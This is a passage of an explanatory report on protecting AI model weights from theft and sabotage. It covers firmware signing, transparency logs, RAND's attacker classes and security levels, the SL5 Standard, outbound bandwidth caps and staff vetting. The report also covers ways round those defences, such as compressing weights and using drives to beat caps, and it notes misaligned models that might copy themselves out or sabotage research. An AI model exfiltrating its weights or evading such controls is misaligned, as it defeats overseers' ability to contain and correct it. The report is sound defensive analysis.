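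The move to quantum-resistant signatures complicates this. Some manufacturers have chosen hash-based signatures for firmware, and these lack the simple addition that makes the Schnorr example work. A manufacturer could instead have the device require separate signatures from three of five listed public keys. This is easier to understand, but the device's earliest code has to support it, so it's mainly an option for new chips.

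### Checking what the signers approve

In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted their code while the company's build system was compiling the software, and the company then signed the result as usual. Adding more honest signers would not have helped if they had all trusted the build system instead of checking its output independently.

A reproducible build makes this check possible. The manufacturer removes anything that varies from one compilation to the next, such as timestamps, so that the same source code and tools always produce the same file. Each signer can then compile the firmware on a separate machine and approve it only if the hashes match. An attacker would have to compromise the source code, the compiler, or enough of those machines.

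Reproducible builds are hard to arrange for server firmware because so many companies contribute to it. A server maker that receives a precompiled module without source code can't rebuild that module, so it has to trust the supplier. A reproducible build also reproduces any back door in the source code, so reviewers still have to read the changes.

### Public logs of signed firmware

A transparency log makes it harder to use a signing key secretly. The manufacturer adds the hash of each release to a public list, which it can extend but can't rewrite without others noticing. The list uses a Merkle tree, the same structure that Sentry uses to hash weights. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the manufacturer sends only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. A server's updater or a key service can refuse any firmware that comes without this proof.

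An insider can still sign malicious firmware, but the log forces them to publish its hash. The manufacturer can watch for entries that it didn't make, and customers can see whether one of them received a version that nobody else has. This is particularly useful against a spy who wants one company's weights and would prefer to send the update only to that company. Independent witnesses also have to compare copies of the log, or a dishonest operator could show the victim a different log from everyone else's.

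A log is much less effective against malicious code in a normal release, because the release's log entry looks legitimate. The log still preserves evidence of which version each customer received. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, outsiders can also check whether the logged hash matches the code.

Several large companies have documented using at least one of these measures, though mostly not for the firmware of physical AI servers they sell or rent out.

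| Company | What it publishes | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A public log of system images | Pixel phones |
| Apple | Software images and a public log; Apple's devices send requests only to servers running logged software | Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of Apple's AI features |
| Intel | Source code that outsiders can rebuild and compare with the official file | The TDX module, which manages confidential virtual machines |
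| AWS | Source code and instructions for a reproducible build | UEFI firmware for some confidential virtual machines |

Apple's system comes closest to what an owner of valuable weights would want, because a server running unlogged software receives no user data. This is much easier for Apple, which designs the chips, builds the servers and writes most of the software, than it would be for a company that rents servers built from other firms' components.

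NVIDIA supplies signed reference values for its accelerators, but a signed file doesn't provide the same protection as a public log. If an insider got NVIDIA to sign a special firmware version and a matching reference value for one customer, other customers would have no obvious way to find out. Manufacturers seldom publish how many people must approve a signature or whether they use threshold signing, so buyers usually can't compare them on this. A large AI company could make disclosing these details a condition of purchase, and could set its key service to withhold data keys from any accelerator whose firmware isn't in a public log.

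## Expert threat assessments and the standards based on them

Laboratory experiments and recorded cases do not show how likely a well-funded attacker is to steal weights from a particular AI company. Companies and governments therefore ask people who have worked in intelligence agencies and security teams for help in deciding which defences to pay for.

Most later work builds on RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, estimates how likely five classes of attacker are to succeed with each, and defines a security level to match each class.

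| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
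| OC5: the top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely" stop most OC4 operations, but says only that somebody "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most OC5 operations.

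### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously done so. Six came from national security agencies, six came from the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers collected estimates, showed the experts tentative scores, revised the scores and then held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND calls the final scores a "center of mass" of opinion because some answers were ranges or comments that could not be averaged.

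A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each point covers another 20 percentage points, up to 5 for more than 80%. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
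| Using a vendor that has access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels, such as leaked radio signals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
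| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

These scores fit the recorded cases fairly well. A crime syndicate is estimated to have a 60% to 80% chance of getting closer to the weights by bribing someone, and at most a 20% chance of doing so by breaking into protected hardware. A company with a limited budget should probably spend it first on reducing the risks from people and suppliers.

The experts' score of 1 for breaking hardware security now looks too low. Since 2024, university researchers have defeated TDX and SEV-SNP with equipment that cost less than the budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker. The experts may have been thinking of devices designed to resist tampering, such as hardware security modules, which processors with TDX or SEV-SNP are not. Even so, an AI company that relies on confidential computing should not be reassured by the score.

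RAND reports that the experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave "very varied responses" on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also agreed more about weak attackers than about states. The scores most relevant to firmware and chips are therefore among the least certain. The experts agreed more about insiders, at least that the danger is significant and deserves a lot of effort.

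RAND used the scores to place each defence, generally introducing it at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it addresses. A scoring error therefore changes a defence's placement only if it crosses that threshold. Mistaking a 2 for a 1, for example, can move a defence up a whole level. Under this rule, protection against hardware tampering would normally start at SL4, because OC3 scored 1 for that attack.

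The scale can also mislead readers about insiders. RAND put them in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment to defending against a crime syndicate. But a firmware engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service is part of that service's operation, which may be OC4 or OC5. A company at SL3 has prepared for the much easier problem of a disgruntled employee acting alone. RAND has since applied the same scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, which a thief can often steal by memorizing them.

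### What the SL5 Standard asks of buildings and chips

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn part of RAND's outline of SL5 into requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and is meant to defend against adversaries in RAND's OC5 category.

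The standard's basic design is a network with no outside connections. Within it, smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves contain every system that has to read the weights, including those for training, answering requests and studying the model's internals. Each enclave stays inside one building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may program interactively there. Researchers and AI models run their experiments elsewhere on the larger network and get only the results they need from the enclave.

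The accelerator has to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server around it. It must itself control which memory the server can read, keep its keys in a separate secure element, encrypt its links to other accelerators and check a signature on every program. It also needs tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators don't fully meet these requirements, partly because NVIDIA's design depends on the host processor.

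Signature checks still allow what the standard calls a composition attack, in which a malicious server runs several approved operations, each harmless alone, in a sequence that copies the weights out. The accelerator's firmware could refuse any sequence that nobody has approved, as in Ascend-CC. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify those in advance. This doesn't need the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software harder to write and change.

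The requirement that accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer seems too weak for the adversary described, because an intelligence service with years to prepare could target the manufacturer's signing key or staff. Requiring the owner's signature as well, as Caliptra allows, would be safer.

For suppliers, the standard relies mostly on existing NIST guidance, which ten of its controls cite. A company should keep an inventory of its suppliers, buy from more than one where it can, and pass its requirements down to the suppliers' own suppliers. It should inspect critical parts before use, for example with X-rays and electrical tests, and screen outside developers who work on them. Before accepting accelerators, it should test a sample to confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

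These checks would catch many counterfeits and some added components, but they would probably miss an accelerator with a few swapped cells in its circuit. The standard also leaves boot checks for the BMC, drives, network cards and other non-accelerator components to existing government frameworks.

The biggest obstacle may be the buyer's weak bargaining position. Thiergart and colleagues write that companies must put their requirements to chipmakers before the design goes to the factory. An AI company competing for scarce accelerators has little power to demand a redesign, let alone to make a chipmaker screen its engineers.

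### Staff vetting and two-person rules

The standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. The requirements then build up:

| Level | What the company adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks, account audits and a standard non-disclosure agreement |
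| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work with the weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. In the protected area, SenL-5 staff must continuously escort everyone else, including a manufacturer's repair technician, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve operations on the weights, preferably through a cryptographic scheme that splits the secret between them.

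The escort rule can stop a technician from fitting an interposer under a memory module, but only if the escort would recognise one. Escorting is also expensive in a building where hardware fails every day. The approval rule does little against malicious code in an official firmware release, because the release would look genuine to both approvers.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. They don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough, since it can't search government intelligence records. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit monitoring. The company's own security chief certifies its buildings, which may provide little assurance without an outside inspector. They also don't know whether suitable accelerators will exist in time, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between sites against a leading state, even with encryption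 devices from two suppliers in series.

### Capping the outbound link

The standard's most useful idea for stored weights is also one of the simplest. A weight file is huge and most of what a model produces is small, so the company can make the enclave's outgoing connection too slow to carry the weights. The time a theft takes is:

time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes / link speed in bits per second

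One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 13 minutes to transfer out at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Link speed | 1 TB | 500 GB | 50 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 4.6 days |

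A one-megabit-per-second link can carry about 125,000 characters of plain text per second, enough for about 300 simultaneous answers if a model writes 400 characters a second for each user. A thief who wanted to stay hidden would have to leave most of that capacity to legitimate traffic. Using 1% of the link, stealing 1 TB would take about 25 years.

The bandwidth cap is one of the few defences that don't depend on trusting the machine that holds the weights, so it helps even if the attacker has compromised the firmware. Someone who controls a server's BMC, UEFI firmware or accelerator may be able to read the weights and falsify every report about them, but can't send data out faster than the line can carry it.

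A cap on outbound transfer speed depends on the device that enforces it. If an administrator can raise the limit through software, an attacker who takes over that device can too, so the speed should be fixed in the hardware. The cap also has to cover every outbound connection, including the management network that connects the BMCs.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was using a less extreme version, limiting the rate of outgoing traffic from the environments that hold its weights. But a company that serves millions of people can't limit its traffic to one megabit per second, and the standard covers only development and internal use. Thiergart asked in the 2025 talk whether companies could keep answering requests at all at SL5.

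An insider can get around the cap by carrying out a drive. Taking 2 TB out of the building in an hour moves data at about 4.4 gigabits per second, over 4,000 times the speed of the capped line. The standard requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the link, so drives will routinely leave the enclave, which makes a theft harder to spot. The company can send the key separately and have two people handle each drive, but it then relies on its staff again.

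Compression also weakens the cap, because a thief who controls a server can shrink the weights before sending them. Going from one byte per parameter to four bits halves the time to 46 days, with some loss of quality, and a smaller model of 100 billion parameters at four bits would take under five days. The company should therefore set the limit by the smallest version worth stealing. It should also account for the number of enclaves, because ten of them sending one megabit per second each could together leak the larger model, uncompressed, in about nine days.

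The cap gives the company time to detect a theft, which helps only if someone is watching for one. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. A cap also can't protect anything small, such as a signing key or an algorithm, and it doesn't stop sabotage.

### NIST's draft, older standards and US defence contracts

NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is a joint project with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST published it in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations. NIST intends it as groundwork for later guidelines, so a company can't yet be audited against it.

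Guo and Tomlinson discuss 14 kinds of threat and rank firmware high, a judgement they base on how servers are designed. Unlike RAND, they give no scores, don't say which experts they asked and don't distinguish an amateur attacker from a state. Their ranking is a reason to pay attention to firmware, but an operator can't determine from it how much to spend on firmware security.

The draft leaves the building, the supply chain and personnel to a related project. This division makes sense for a standards agency with several teams, but it is awkward for firmware.

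The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used older standards, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that they work well for the systems they were written for but not for such a data centre. For instance, they don't treat checkpoints as portable copies of the model. They also assume that an operator can inspect traffic at a few points, whereas accelerators exchange enormous volumes of data directly with one another.

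The foundation is especially concerned about the management network, where an attacker can use one compromised BMC to reach many others. It recommends giving this network the strictest protection, vetting firmware suppliers, and adding AI-specific requirements to existing standards. The SL5 Task Force published such a standard a month later.

All of these documents are voluntary for most companies. Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 could have more force. It directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering theft, tampering, insiders and the supply chain, and to apply it to contractors through procurement rules. Companies that don't sell to the department can ignore the framework, but several leading AI companies want defence contracts, and running one secure system for the military and a weaker one for the same weights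 elsewhere would be expensive.

### What AI companies have promised

Many AI companies publish frameworks that set out what protection a model needs once it reaches a dangerous capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of these frameworks and lists weight security as a common element. The companies differ in which attackers they commit to stopping.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, set a standard meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, or states that target the company with advanced methods. Expected measures included controls on how the company buys hardware. Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's levels, and the highest level its 2025 versions recommended was SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research. None of these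 versions committed either company to SL5.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticized the security promises AI companies had made at that time. For a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2), which isn't meant to stop insiders. Nevo read OpenAI's framework as committing the company to no concrete security measures. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a customer or regulator needs to check the current text.

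In its version, Anthropic openly said it wasn't yet defending against states and the insiders they recruit, who are the attackers most likely to use a firmware implant, a bribed supplier or an altered chip. Frameworks also describe what a company intends, so an outsider can't tell from one whether the BMCs have the latest patches.

### Whether companies can reach SL5 without government

Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states, and thinks such a facility is unlikely without US government support. Nevo's proposal includes government-owned data centres run with private partners, quarterly attack exercises led by the NSA and other agencies, and the release of anti-tamper technology that the government has so far kept to itself.

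Thiergart also believes SL5 needs government involvement, but warns against simply copying government methods. US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, many of its best engineers aren't US citizens, and dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would badly slow research.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* seems more optimistic, since it presents an SL5 design that somebody could build today with proven technology. But the design covers only trained models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Those limits suit an emergency service or a military user much better than a company that changes its models every few weeks. The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. A company could probably build a secure place to keep and run a finished model, but training the next one there would be much harder.

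Government help matters most where it provides things that companies can't buy, such as intelligence about who is trying to recruit their staff and access to vetted chip factories. But it also brings a risk, because the same agencies tamper with equipment. A foreign customer who has read about the NSA intercepting servers may not be reassured by the NSA's help in securing a data centre.

These experts' opinions aren't independent, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nevo is the first author of RAND's 2024 report and a senior author of another expert survey, in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Three security specialists appear in the acknowledgements of both the RAND report and the SL5 Standard. The experts may well be right, and few people have the relevant experience.

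### Whether the cost is justified

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The argument for public funding is that a company suffers only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and falls behind its rivals if it invests in security and they don't.

Suppose a facility costs $30 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. Building it benefits society if a theft would do more than $100 billion of harm. But a company that bears a tenth of the harm would want to build it only if the total exceeded $1 trillion, so it wouldn't want to build the facility if the harm fell between those two figures.

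Critics can fairly reply that nobody knows how large the harm would be or whether the 30-point figure is right. The benefit also shrinks if competitors develop similar models within months, because a thief then gains little by stealing one. Thiergart answers that sabotage would still matter in a close race, perhaps more than theft. That is plausible, but it supports a different set of defences. Isolation and vetting help against both theft and sabotage, whereas a cap on outgoing data does not stop someone from altering the weights.

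Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank security projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where cheaper projects such as a shared library of security resources did best. Specifications for security testing came second on that list, and some of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing. They disclose this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

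Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both try to avoid the question of cost by asking only that companies be able to adopt SL5 if models become dangerous enough. This makes sense for research and for negotiations with chipmakers, but it saves less on buildings and hardware, because a company that wants to switch within six months must already have most of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI has begun to automate AI research.

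### AI systems as attackers

RAND's scale measures attackers in people, months and dollars. The results that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026 are hard to place on it. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose builders had reviewed the design for security and hadn't planted any way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fastest run as five hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50.

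That budget and time fit RAND's amateur category, but the result is closer to its crime syndicate category (OC3). RAND gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and gave OC3 60% to 80%. It marked seven attacks whose nature it expected to change quickly, including social engineering and stealing a model through its answers, but not finding unknown flaws or compromising equipment. Since then, AI has found an 18-year-old flaw in the firmware that most servers are based on.

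RAND's figures are for a single operation, but low prices also let an attacker try repeatedly. An amateur's $1,000 would pay for 20 runs at $50 each. If the runs were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time.

The test has important limits because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that this slightly earlier model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. But OpenAI said before the model's release that it couldn't rule out its "Critical" level, which includes developing working attacks on many hardened, real-world systems without human help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their defences.

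The scale therefore needs new scores more than it needs replacing. AI makes it easier to find flaws, write exploits and analyse firmware without source code, so companies should assume that OC2 and OC3 attackers can now do much of what RAND expected only from states. AI helps less with opening a server, getting hired by a chipmaker or bribing a technician, so RAND's scores for those attacks have probably stayed more accurate. Defences that rely on using up an attacker's time and skill become less effective, but a bandwidth limit that makes a terabyte take 93 days to send out works regardless of the attacker's skill.

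The head start in the institute's test makes the test weaker evidence about outsiders but more relevant to AI systems that work inside a company, because an AI agent that writes code or runs experiments already has an account and network access. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models that might copy themselves out or sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider, but version 0.1 of their standard has no measures specifically for them. Background checks and travel notices can't be used on a model, but isolation, signed code and the bandwidth cap still apply as long as the company doesn't let the model administer the servers that enforce them.
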